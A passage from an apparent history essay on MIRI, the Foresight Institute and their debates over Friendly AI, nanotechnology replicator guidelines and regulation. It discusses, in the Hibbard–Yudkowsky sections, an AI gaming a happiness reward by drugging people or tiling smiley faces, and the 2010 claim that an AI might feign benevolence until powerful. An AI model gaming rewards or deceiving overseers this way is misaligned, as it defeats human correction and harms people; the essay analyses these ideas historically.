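The 2007 wording replaced "Friendly" with "safe, stable", which barely changed the emphasis on safety. The institute's plans for building AI changed more. Creating an AI was its whole purpose in 2000 and the last of four items in 2013, and by 2026 MIRI wanted nobody to create one.

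Any single date for the change is somewhat arbitrary, because Yudkowsky started working on safety before he fully accepted that the old argument had failed.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the institute was worrying about the wrong people. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's desktop, and that the computers' owners would choose the AIs' values. A company would build an AI to seek profit, and a government would build one to seek political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement and a regulator could make these AIs protect everyone's interests.

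Hibbard also complained that the institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them to suit itself. An AI would have to be superintelligent to work out the full meaning of Friendliness, and until then the programmers would decide what it learned to value.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that someone would do so by accident. A general who wanted an AI to conquer the world would need the same unsolved science as a philanthropist who wanted one to cure disease, because neither knew how to give an AI any chosen goal reliably. An AI built without that science "would not hear what they thought they had said", so people fighting over its values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He accepted the complaint about definitions and called his theory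 "confessedly incomplete". A finished version would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it knew how to perform.

Who owns an AI matters a great deal if somebody can control its goals, but little otherwise. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the problem of control would use the solution for something "so small and mean". This was a weak answer, since plenty of brilliant people have built weapons for governments.

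They also disagreed about how AI would arrive. According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard's politics made sense only if AI entered society gradually and everyone's technology improved at about the same rate. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull suddenly ahead. So far, events have been closer to what Hibbard expected, with several large companies releasing steadily better systems that run on enormous computers.

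### What people would want if they knew more

In the same reply, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of giving an AI "a morality frozen in time". He thought later generations would almost certainly find 2003 barbaric, just as people in 2003 found the early twentieth century barbaric. Seven years later, he and colleagues wrote that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

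Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a solution, which he first called "Collective Volition" and later "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. For example, if a thirsty man reached for a glass of poison thinking it was water, the AI would give him water.

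Like the superintelligence Yudkowsky had imagined in 1998, this AI would investigate what to do, but it would study human wishes instead of looking for a morality independent of them. Its programmers would give it the goal of acting on what it found, so the design didn't assume that knowing what to do would make the AI want to do it. Nobody knew how to build such an AI, and Yudkowsky warned that defining Friendliness was not even the most important problem.

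In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. The objection is serious because people who knew all the same facts might still disagree about how much suffering a given amount of freedom is worth. As Hibbard understood it, the system would then not create any superintelligent minds. He pointed out that this would not stop another project from creating them by a different method, particularly if supporters of Yudkowsky had taken his advice to ignore the politics.

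### Smiley faces

Hibbard had published his own proposal in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learning into more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy. In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that an AI could earn this reward by drugging everyone, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

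By June 2006, Yudkowsky had changed the example from mannequins to molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy. The new version appeared in the draft of a chapter published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophic risks. He supported the point with a story about an American army project in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well, but the researchers later discovered that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story may be apocryphal, but a machine that learns from examples can pick up a different rule from the one its trainers intended, as long as both rules fit the examples.

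Hibbard (2006) protested that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He also argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would certainly not fool it.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not review its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." A young AI cannot fill a galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for doing so, and its idea of a smile may therefore include them. When it becomes intelligent enough to know that people meant something else, that knowledge doesn't change what it finds rewarding. He admitted that he had "lingered" for years in a similar error.

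Hibbard thought that a machine intelligent enough to know what people meant would pursue it, just as Yudkowsky had once thought that a machine intelligent enough to know what was right would do it. Both arguments lacked a step from knowing to acting. In Hibbard's revised 2004 design, the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, and those it currently recognised as people would confirm or correct its judgements. But if it had already begun to count mannequins as people, it would take their painted smiles as confirmation.

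Hibbard seems to have eventually accepted at least part of the criticism. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, includes a September 2012 piece called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". He became a research associate of the institute three months later.

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer held the ideas in his own "Creating Friendly AI", and that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do". In 1998 he had thought that a superintelligence might break people up for spare atoms because morality required it, but in the 2008 chapter he thought it might do so simply because it could use the atoms and had no reason to leave them where they were.

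### From building it to stopping it

MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem, which is how to make a superintelligent machine's goals match human values. It says its own efforts have failed, that the leading companies will probably succeed in building such a machine first, and that the default outcome is human extinction. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon. That September, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

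MIRI still holds that one technology will decide the future, and that this technology is possible and may be near. It also still thinks a small group can affect the outcome, though now mainly by informing other people. It has reversed the early beliefs that a smarter machine would be benevolent and that nobody can prevent the technology's arrival.

The institute's founder, Yudkowsky, had argued against regulation for years before that second reversal. In "The Plan to Singularity", he told supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI and, if necessary, to evade it, perhaps by moving the project to Australia or China. In the *Principles*, he argued that a ban in the democracies would leave dangerous technologies to rogue states and terrorists. In May 2003 he challenged anyone to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable" that would help, and said that no advocate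 had yet done so. Hibbard sent him a draft. In 2010 the institute still thought a restrictive treaty would be "difficult to enforce". MIRI has since answered Yudkowsky's challenge itself with its draft agreement.

Enforcement looks easier than it did in 2000, when Yudkowsky planned to run the final version of his AI on rented supercomputers. Training the most capable systems now takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But states still have strong reasons to cheat, and a cheaper method of training would make cheating easier.

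The failure of the old argument is also not enough to show that extinction is the default. If intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, a superintelligence might have almost any goals, including good ones. In 2010 the institute argued that most goals would be dangerous because people need scarce resources that an AI could use for something else. It added that an AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop. These are reasons for serious concern, but the likelihood of extinction depends on how well developers can shape an AI's goals and check the result, and researchers disagree widely about that.

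Anyone who accepts MIRI's estimate has to weigh it against the deaths that would occur during a delay, which mattered a great deal to Yudkowsky in the *Principles*. He wrote that 150,000 people died every day, and that he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until the Singularity. At that rate, if superintelligence could have saved everyone, a year's delay would mean about 55 million avoidable deaths, or about 0.9 per cent of the people alive in 2000. Counting only the people alive then, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. Yudkowsky saw little risk that a delay could reduce when he expected a superintelligence to do what was right. But if extinction is the default, even a delay of several decades could be justified.

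## Whether a small group could steer the outcome

Most of the founders thought nobody could bring about a long delay, so they never had to weigh the harm one might do. They also believed that a few people who prepared early could change how the technology arrived. These beliefs are hard to reconcile. If companies and armies want assemblers so much that no government can stop them, it is hard to see what a small charity could do. Governments have police forces and research budgets, so they should be able to change the course of events a good deal more than a dozen people at a weekend workshop can.

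### Why Drexler expected bans to fail

The claim that nobody could stop the technology is older than the Foresight Institute. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Feynman's 1959 lecture described the manipulation of atoms as "a development which I think cannot be avoided". Drexler gave competition as the reason. In the institute's summary of his argument, a local ban would do little to hold back commercial and military technology, and would drive the work underground or offshore. Researchers who respected the law would stop, leaving the field to those who cared least about rules and worked where nobody could inspect them.

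In Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of their 1991 book, the founders later imagined how a race might begin. In their scenario, Japan takes the lead, partly because cheap spaceflight appeals to people living on crowded islands. Europe resents Japanese progress and joins the race. The United States starts late but partly catches up through its skill with software. Armed forces on all sides begin public and secret programmes, and the strategists who play out a nanotechnology war are shaken by the result.

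This is a good argument against a ban in one country. It is much weaker against a worldwide ban, and Drexler had acknowledged that worldwide controls might prevent assemblers. It also shows only that a ban would eventually fail, and one that held for twenty years would still give people that long to work on defences.

Drexler could hold both beliefs because stopping a technology requires more groups to cooperate than shaping it does. If twenty groups could build an assembler and each is independently 95 per cent likely to obey a ban, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Making the first assembler safe requires persuading only the group that will build it. A small organisation with good arguments might manage that, particularly if it starts before the group has chosen its methods. But the second group may be less careful, so a safe first assembler helps only if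 its owners stay ahead or use their lead to build defences.

### Consortium, sealed laboratory, fact forum, hypertext

Drexler wanted a large consortium to develop the core technology in the open, so that rival countries could see the work and would have less reason to suspect preparations for war. Researchers would run dangerous experiments in sealed laboratories, because he thought an accident with replicators could be irreversible. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he wrote in the passage on grey goo in *Engines of Creation*, which *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* reprints. Outside the laboratories, people would have assemblers that could make only approved products.

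He also wanted better ways to settle technical disputes. In a "fact forum", experts would argue under rules of due process before an impartial but knowledgeable jury, which would decide only what the scientific facts were. Politicians would then choose a policy. In the quarrel with Smalley, a jury could have made each man say exactly which claim he was defending, and might have established early on that both thought some reactions would work and disagreed only about how many.

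Hypertext publishing would do a similar job continuously, because a reader who opened an article would find the replies linked to it. Foresight tried this on a small scale when it published its guidelines, using a program called Crit that let anyone attach comments to a passage.

The consortium was the most important of these proposals and the hardest to bring about. It required the powers that race each other in the 1991 scenario to cooperate, and Foresight could not make them do so. Gubrud, the physicist who spoke at its 1997 conference, thought the approach relied too much on the right side being strong. In his paper, now in the Foresight Institute's archive, he argued for arms control, verification and eventually an integrated international security system. He admitted that this would take "unprecedented levels of cooperation and restraint", but thought the alternative led towards another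 world war.

Fact forums did not catch on either. A contributor to a discussion on the Foresight Institute's website said that science courts "don't seem to have taken off". The contributor thought people needed policy recommendations as well as agreement on facts, and suggested trying citizens' juries.

### The guidelines of 2000

Foresight's most practical attempt to steer the outcome began with a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. Twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson, Bennett, Merkle and Miller, drafted rules for developers of molecular manufacturing. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June 2000.

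The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The Foresight Institute suggested several ways to ensure this:

- A replicator could depend on one artificial fuel, or on an artificial "vitamin", that does not exist in nature. It would stop soon after leaving the tank that supplied it.
- It could receive its instructions by broadcast instead of carrying them. Switching off the transmitter would then stop the copying.
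- Control signals could run through the whole device, so that no part of it would work alone.
- Designers could program in a date on which the machine would shut down.

Other clauses were meant to keep replicators from evolving. Living things can evolve because an organism with a small error in its copied DNA often still works, and occasionally works better. The drafters wanted developers to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would completely scramble the decoded version. The resulting machine would not work at all, so natural selection would have no working variants to act on. This is an elegant precaution against accidents, but it would not stop a person who had the key.

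The drafters also separated products from the means of making them. Anyone could buy what molecular manufacturing produced unless it threatened global security, but the ability to develop the technology should go, whenever possible, only to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines. Governments and companies that refused should, if possible, suffer a competitive disadvantage by losing access to designs and markets. This penalty works only if those who follow the guidelines are ahead, because a government that ignores them and develops the technology first will have little need for anyone else's designs.

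The model was a set of rules that the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s for research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to. The precedent shows that scientists can regulate themselves early and relax the rules later. It is less encouraging in two other ways. The NIH paid for much of the research it wanted to regulate, whereas Foresight paid for almost none. Biologists had also voluntarily halted some experiments in 1974 while they worked out the rules, and Foresight thought that kind of pause impractical.

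### Joy's case for giving up research

Foresight had discussed these dangers for years before most people heard of them. In January 2000 Neil Jacobstein gave a talk at Stanford, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*. He promised to cover risks "not usually talked about in the research community" and then to propose guidelines. Jacobstein had attended the Monterey workshop and became the guidelines' main reviser. The workshop participants were still debating whether to publish the guidelines widely when *Wired* printed "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that April.

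Its author, Bill Joy, co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He agreed with the founders that the technology was feasible and would be enormously powerful. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each could produce things that copy themselves, and none required rare materials or large installations. Joy thought a small group could change the outcome by destroying everyone, because knowledge alone might be enough to make a plague or a replicator, whereas only a government could build a nuclear bomb.

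He concluded that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, and he called this "relinquishment". His best precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. It did so partly because terrorists and hostile states could easily copy the weapons once someone had done the hard work of creating them.

Foresight invited Joy to a workshop session in May 2000, where one of his constructive suggestions was to require developers to carry insurance. Insurers charge careless laboratories more than careful ones, so safety would save money, and the published guidelines proposed discounts for developers who complied. The scheme suits ordinary accidents better than grey goo, the accident Joy feared most, because grey goo would leave nobody to pay or collect on a policy.

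Foresight's drafters answered that relinquishment might avoid the risks if a ban were 100 per cent effective, but that if it were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology and use it. The strength of this argument depends on how many groups could build a replicator. If each group had a one in 10,000 chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be about one in 1,000 with ten groups and about 63 per cent with 10,000. A ban is therefore most likely to work early, while the technology is still very difficult, as it was in 2000.

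The same objection applies to the guidelines, because anyone willing to evade a ban would also ignore a voluntary code. The guidelines work better against accidents. If 9,999 out of 10,000 laboratories take precautions, most careless accidents will not happen, though the last laboratory can still do terrible harm on purpose. Foresight's drafters recognised this difference and said the guidelines covered most of the risks of normal development but could only reduce the risk of abuse.

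Both sides appealed to the record on biological weapons. In 2000 Foresight's drafters granted that moral repugnance might have limited the development and use of these weapons, although they were relatively easy to make. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, stressed instead that the treaty against them "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". Both points are fair, since the treaty did not stop a large secret programme, but the weapons have killed very few people since. A similar record for replicators would not be reassuring if one use were enough to cause a catastrophe.

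Jacobstein also used Joy's own point about materials to argue against a ban. Governments have partly controlled nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, but nobody can restrict carbon, which makes the technology so dangerous but also makes a ban harder to enforce. He added that the people least affected by poverty, disease and natural disasters should not lightly give up a technology that might relieve these problems.

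The Singularity Institute rejected relinquishment too. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues replied to Joy that well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and that benefits this large would make countries unwilling to keep a restrictive treaty. More's Proactionary Principle put the burden of proof on people who, like Joy, wanted to restrict technology. The institute, now called MIRI, has since moved much closer to Joy's position and wants a halt to work towards superintelligence.

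### Who adopted the guidelines?

Foresight revised its guidelines several times as Drexler's designs and the politics of nanotechnology changed.

| Subject | 2000 (version 3.7) | 2004 (version 4) | 2006 (draft version 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replicators | Acceptable if they cannot copy themselves in nature | Manufacturing should not use them, and other uses need approval and controls | Manufacturing does not need them, but safe types might serve in medicine, monitoring and defence |
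| Treaties | None endorsed, with "reasonable arguments on both sides" | Should not cover the technology itself, but might cover particular applications | Might cover particular weapons, and better sensors could make cheating easier to detect |
| Professional norms, or "soft law" | Industry should regulate itself whenever possible | As effective as law "in some instances" | "At least as effective" as law in preventing unsafe practices |

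The biggest change came in 2004, after Drexler and Phoenix argued that factories did not need replicators. The original drafters had tried to make replicators safe, but now the first advice to manufacturers was to leave them out.

That year Jacobstein also turned the guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users would score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item, for maximum totals of 40, 40 and 55 respectively. The Foresight Institute said that precise scoring was unnecessary, and the total would have been a misleading measure of safety. A company could build replicators that survived in the wild, score zero on the item covering this and full marks on the other seven, and report 35 out of 40.

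Foresight hoped that organisations sponsoring research on molecular manufacturing would endorse and adopt the guidelines. In his history of the guidelines, Jacobstein concedes that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". He lists many occasions when people presented them. Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and David Forrest, also of Foresight, cited them at a Senate subcommittee's round table in April 2006. But Jacobstein names no laboratory, company or government agency that had adopted them.

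Most of the support for the guidelines came from people who had helped to write them. Freitas, who had reviewed the guidelines, and Merkle, who had revised them, backed an earlier version in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Reynolds (2001), a University of Tennessee law professor who had attended the Monterey workshop, took the subject to environmental lawyers in *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology* and invited more of them to join what he called "a group project". According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the group belonged from July 2005 to the American advisory body for international nanotechnology standards. Membership gave it a say in terms and measurements but did not commit anyone to its rules on replicators.

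Nobody could build a replicator, so few organisations had any reason to adopt rules for one. The lack of adopters is therefore little evidence of whether the guidelines would have worked. It does show how hard it is to prepare early, when the danger is too remote to give developers a reason to sign. Once it was close, they would have had strong commercial reasons to refuse.

### Administration or speed

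Treder and Phoenix started the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 on the premise that molecular manufacturing might arrive suddenly. They thought that someone would then have to administer it deliberately, because good habits among researchers would not be enough.

Some arithmetic shows why the change might be sudden. A desktop nanofactory that makes a kilogram of product an hour needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. A single arm that can copy itself would reach that number in 54 doublings. If each doubling takes a day, that is less than eight weeks, which is too short for a legislature to pass a law, let alone for countries to negotiate a treaty. If each takes a month, it is four and a half years. Nobody knew which figure was closer, or whether the first arm could copy itself at all, but little would be lost by planning early if the change turned out to be slow. Phoenix therefore outlined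 thirty studies that he considered essential and a design for a primitive nanofactory.

Phoenix thought Foresight was neglecting this work. In 2009, after a reception for Hall as Foresight's new president, Phoenix wrote that he would watch whether the group moved beyond its focus on "Advancing Beneficial Nanotechnology" and also addressed the negative implications. If it did not, he wrote, his own organisation would have to provide the balance.

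Hall answered on the Foresight Institute's blog that by far the greatest danger was that nanotechnology would come too late, or that the wrong people would develop it because the right ones had been slow. He pointed out that new technology saves lives. An oxygen tent had arguably saved his life when he was two, and a heart-lung machine the hospital had acquired within the previous year had saved his father's. He imagined *Homo habilis* setting up panels to study fire. The panels might have correctly predicted every burn and accident and still rejected fire, because nobody could have foreseen steam engines or a flight to the Moon.

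Hall was right that dangers are often easier to imagine than benefits. But fire is a reassuring example because people could survive their mistakes with it. If one band burned down its camp, other bands could learn from the accident, which might not be possible with replicators. Hall's reply also changed Foresight's strategy. In 1986 Drexler had wanted time to prepare institutions, whereas Hall hoped to control the outcome mainly by having responsible people develop the technology quickly.

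### Building it themselves

The Singularity Institute took the same idea further and planned to be the responsible people. An organisation that builds the decisive machine first does not have to persuade anyone else to act responsibly. In theory, this removes the conflict between the two premises, because a group can believe that someone will certainly build the technology and still determine the outcome by building it first. But the competition that made AI seem unstoppable also made a tiny charity unlikely to win. The plan depended on the founders believing that insight mattered far more than money or staff, as Yudkowsky did once he thought he had a theory of general intelligence.

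The institute also prepared for the possibility that someone else would build advanced AI first. On 14 June 2001, a year to the day after Foresight's announcement, it published the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky hoped would do for AI what Foresight's guidelines were meant to do for nanotechnology. They recommended features for developers to build into an AI, and *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained the reasoning behind them. Foresight's rules mostly limited what a machine could physically do, whereas the institute's had to shape an AI's goals, which nobody knew how to do reliably.

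Yudkowsky opposed government regulation of AI. Hibbard quotes him predicting that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and arguing that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. Bright researchers may be better at solving the safety problem, but they may also wrongly believe they have solved it. In 1998, Yudkowsky himself was confident of conclusions that he later thought could have killed everyone.

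Drexler and Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, both praised *Creating Friendly AI*, but the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* does not record any outside project adopting the guidelines in the four years after their release. By 2006 Yudkowsky had disowned the ideas behind them.

Meanwhile, the institute had very few people to build its own AI. It had three founders in July 2000 and could not take tax-exempt donations until April 2001. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and a former volunteer joined as advocacy director a month later.

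Money was just as scarce. Thiel and others matched donations up to $100,000 in the fundraising campaign that ended in February 2006, so the campaign raised about $200,000. That would have covered about a tenth of the supercomputer rental in Yudkowsky's January 2000 plan, leaving nothing to pay the programmers.

By 2010 the institute had adjusted its plans to its size. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it was "too small to carry out all the needed research" and would try to start research programmes for others to continue. They hoped computer scientists would study stable goals, neuroscientists would study brain emulation, and social scientists would look for ways to avoid an arms race. They planned to recruit these researchers through conferences and visiting fellowships, much as Foresight had been doing since 1989.

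## How outsiders compared and confused the groups

Foresight and the Singularity Institute recruited at their own conferences, which drew many of the same people, and outsiders had trouble telling the two organisations apart. Some mistook one organisation for another. Some identified the organisation correctly but attributed another group's beliefs to it. Others placed all the groups in a single movement, which may or may not be a mistake, depending on what the members of a movement have to share.

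### Two organisations called Singularity

A Singularity University existed alongside the Singularity Institute from 2008. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), announced the university at a conference in February 2009. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, the university expected about 40 students for its first session, on a NASA campus in Silicon Valley. It taught future leaders in business, science and government about fast-moving technologies, and had no plan to build a self-improving AI or work out how to make one safe.

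The two organisations did have real links. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a long-standing follower of the institute, Kurzweil helped launch its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006 and served on its board in the years up to 2010. But a commenter who had looked at the board's minutes replied that Kurzweil hadn't known he was a member for most of that time, because of a misunderstanding with Tyler Emerson, then the executive director. The list of directors therefore made the connection look much closer than it was.

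The summit added to the confusion because its speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Kurzweil, Drexler, Bostrom, Hanson, Thiel and Peter Diamandis, the university's other founder, among past speakers. The event regularly drew more than 800 people, and some of them assumed that running it was all the institute did.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and web domain. It planned to organise future summits around its own courses, which ranged from biotechnology to design. Even in its press release, the university was inconsistent about who had founded the summit, crediting the institute near the top and Kurzweil and Thiel near the bottom.

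The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years and would now turn to research. That description is probably accurate, but it is surprising because the charity's stated purpose until 2006 was to create an AI.

The institute took its new name on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion with the university, and that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Sources that date the change to 2012 probably give the date of the summit's sale instead. The confusion continued after the sale and the name change. One member of the institute explained the sale to an acquaintance, who then offered him a product, assuming that the institute had bought the summit.

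### What Kurzweil meant by the word

The confusion mattered most when people rejected the institute because of an argument it did not make. In 2012 the institute asked readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, to suggest a new name for it. The request, *Suggest alternate names for the singularity*, describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its views to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, although the summary did not mention accelerating change. A friend in Britain avoided the word "singularity" when he discussed the risks of AI, because people he knew found Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

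Three meanings of "Singularity" were in use by then:

| Meaning | Main advocates | Central claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, the Singularity Institute | A machine that can improve its own intelligence will do so repeatedly and soon far surpass people | Each improvement makes the next much harder, so the gains die away |
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology improves exponentially until it transforms human life | The long-running trends level off |
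| Event horizon | Vinge | People cannot predict what happens once minds greater than theirs exist | Forecasts about such minds prove reliable |

Kurzweil's exponential curves and the institute's main argument, about an intelligence explosion, could each be wrong without affecting the other. If computer chips stopped improving tomorrow, Kurzweil would lose some of his best evidence, but someone might still write a self-improving program for existing chips. If every technology instead kept improving exponentially for a century, with people directing the work throughout, Kurzweil's curves would hold without an intelligence explosion.

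The researcher's mistake was understandable. Yudkowsky himself had used Moore's law in 1996 to predict when the Singularity would happen, so the critique would have been a reasonable reply to his email that November. One LessWrong reader suggested that the researcher might have skimmed the summary after all. The institute had written in its first paragraph that AI would "snowball" beyond some threshold, which could easily sound like another forecast of exponential growth.

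The Singularity Institute blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book for the change in meaning, but he had used "singularity" that way earlier. According to *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a page of Foresight Institute blog posts, Kurzweil's new website used the word in early 2001 for a future acceleration of technology so extreme that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The Singularity Institute, then less than a year old, had chosen a name whose meaning was already in dispute.

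A few LessWrong readers saw advantages in the old name. One pointed out that clever people interested in accelerating change would find the institute because of it. Another supported a name about AI safety but worried that it might put off donors who wanted AI sooner, though he did not know how many there were. If he was right, some of the institute's donors had misunderstood its purpose or remembered the purpose it had in 2000.

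The institute had expected to keep its name for at least another year, but the sale brought the change forward. In the university's press release, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said only that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened". *The Singularity Wars* is more critical, saying that the university mostly taught next-generation technology and had little to do with the Singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense. A commenter replied that helping people use accelerating technology was exactly what Kurzweil's sense implied.

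### Portraits in the press

Journalists had been writing about these circles long before the university existed. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute*, a researcher's account of a 2006 visit to Foresight's offices, describes two tightly packed file drawers of press clippings dating back to 1986.

The best-known portrait of the Extropians is Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians", which appeared in *Wired* in October 1994. Regis knew Drexler's work well and published a book on nanotechnology the following year. The article describes nanotechnology, along with cryonics and uploading, as one of the ways Extropians hoped to escape human limits.

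The Observer (1995) gave British readers a similar mixture in a cover story the following March. It listed nanotechnology after Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory, comic books and cryonics, and just before "assorted weird sciences". It also described the T-shirts, the special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!"

This coverage was fair to the Extropy Institute, which had a handshake and did not think any single technology decisive. But it was a poor introduction to nanotechnology, because a reader who first met the subject there would have taken it for one of the group's enthusiasms, to accept or reject along with the rest. Drexler claimed that assemblers would transform the world regardless of what people thought of their advocates. Readers could misunderstand Foresight's argument even if the newspaper and the magazine printed nothing false about the group.

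Ben Goertzel, the AI entrepreneur who later praised "Creating Friendly AI", was more direct in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). He named Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and the roboticist Hans Moravec as well-known figures behind the Extropian movement. Drexler had written for *Extropy*, but that did not make him a leader of the group. Goertzel also quoted an exchange in which an interviewer refused to compare the poorest people with "failed reptilian strains", and Moravec answered, "But I would." Goertzel commented that Extropianism starts to seem dangerous when put this way. Moravec's answer is evidence of his own views, and perhaps of what his associates would tolerate, but none of More's principles implies it.

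The Singularity Institute got a more accurate portrait than either of the older groups. Declan McCullagh's "Making HAL Your Pal", published by Wired News in April 2001, reported on the draft of "Creating Friendly AI". McCullagh wrote that Yudkowsky believed computers might become far more intelligent than people and harm them, perhaps with nanotechnology, unless designers built in friendliness. The article treated nanotechnology as something an AI might use, as Yudkowsky did in his argument. It probably helped that McCullagh was writing about one document by one person.

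Sometimes the groups' own supporters made them harder to tell apart. In the winter of 2000–2001, the British edition of the technology news site ZDNet ran an article on the dangers of AI, in which Minsky agreed that robots might soon wipe people out and said he was encouraging AI experts to take part in the Foresight Institute's work. Foresight proudly posted the passage on its blog. A reader would have concluded from Minsky's remarks that Foresight worked to make AI safe.

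### "Singularity" and "foresight"

In a 2009 post introducing its work to new readers, the Foresight Institute wrote that it had a lot in common with several newer institutes with "singularity" in their names. It said that "singularity" emphasises what people cannot know about coming changes, for instance because smarter-than-human AIs are making them, while "foresight" emphasises what people can know. The institute acknowledged that this difference might be only philosophical.

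This account of Vinge's idea, which people had taken seriously, is accurate. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea on the Extropians' list, with Vinge and Yudkowsky taking part. Finney began with the tempting analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. If so, people have as little hope of analysing posthuman behaviour as an insect has of understanding human society.

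The contrast does not fit the Singularity Institute, however. Yudkowsky's "The Plan to Singularity" discussed software modules, budgets and target dates, and he said that he wrote it partly "to explain how the Singularity can be reached". He also wrote about the period after the Singularity in his 1998 "Singularity Analysis", which he subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses".

The institute was even more confident on its early website. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, the satire on old forecasts, reproduces a passage saying that the institute relied on its design and development plan to answer whether transhuman minds would be friendly and when the Singularity would occur. For its own design, the institute answered "Yes" to the question about friendliness, and it made this a founding premise by adding that it would not exist if it did not believe it.

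Foresight did not keep to its side of the contrast either. Within a few paragraphs of the same post, it used "Singularity" both for something people could not know and for a coming jump in economic growth, predicting the growth rate and the likely decades. It called this jump the second half of the information technology revolution.

The groups differed in how much established theory they could draw on. Drexler could use undisputed physics to calculate how stiff a molecular arm had to be, but Yudkowsky had no accepted theory of minds from which to calculate whether his AI would be friendly. Foresight's definition of "singularity" would have described the state of his knowledge well, but he did not use the word that way.

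### The same people in the same rooms

Outsiders had good reasons to connect the groups. When Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a" to the Extropians' list on 18 May 2000, he signed as both "Member, Extropy Institute" and "Senior Associate, Foresight Institute". He had rushed to finish the paper for a Foresight gathering, and wrote that he would take it there if he could print it out.

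The first post on Foresight's blog announced the paper, mostly in Yudkowsky's own words. The Foresight Institute published his announcement under a joke heading, much as it later passed on news items that other readers sent in, but the post looks like a nanotechnology group's endorsement of a plan to build AI. The Foresight Institute gave the title of Senior Associate to members who promised to support the group for five years, though the title is easy to mistake for a research position. Kurzweil was also a Senior Associate.

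The connection continued after Yudkowsky had his own organisation, the Singularity Institute. In April 2001 he announced on Foresight's blog that the institute could now take tax-deductible donations, and reminded readers to attend the Singularity interest group at Foresight's gathering that weekend. The institute was seeking support from another charity's supporters, apparently with Foresight's approval.

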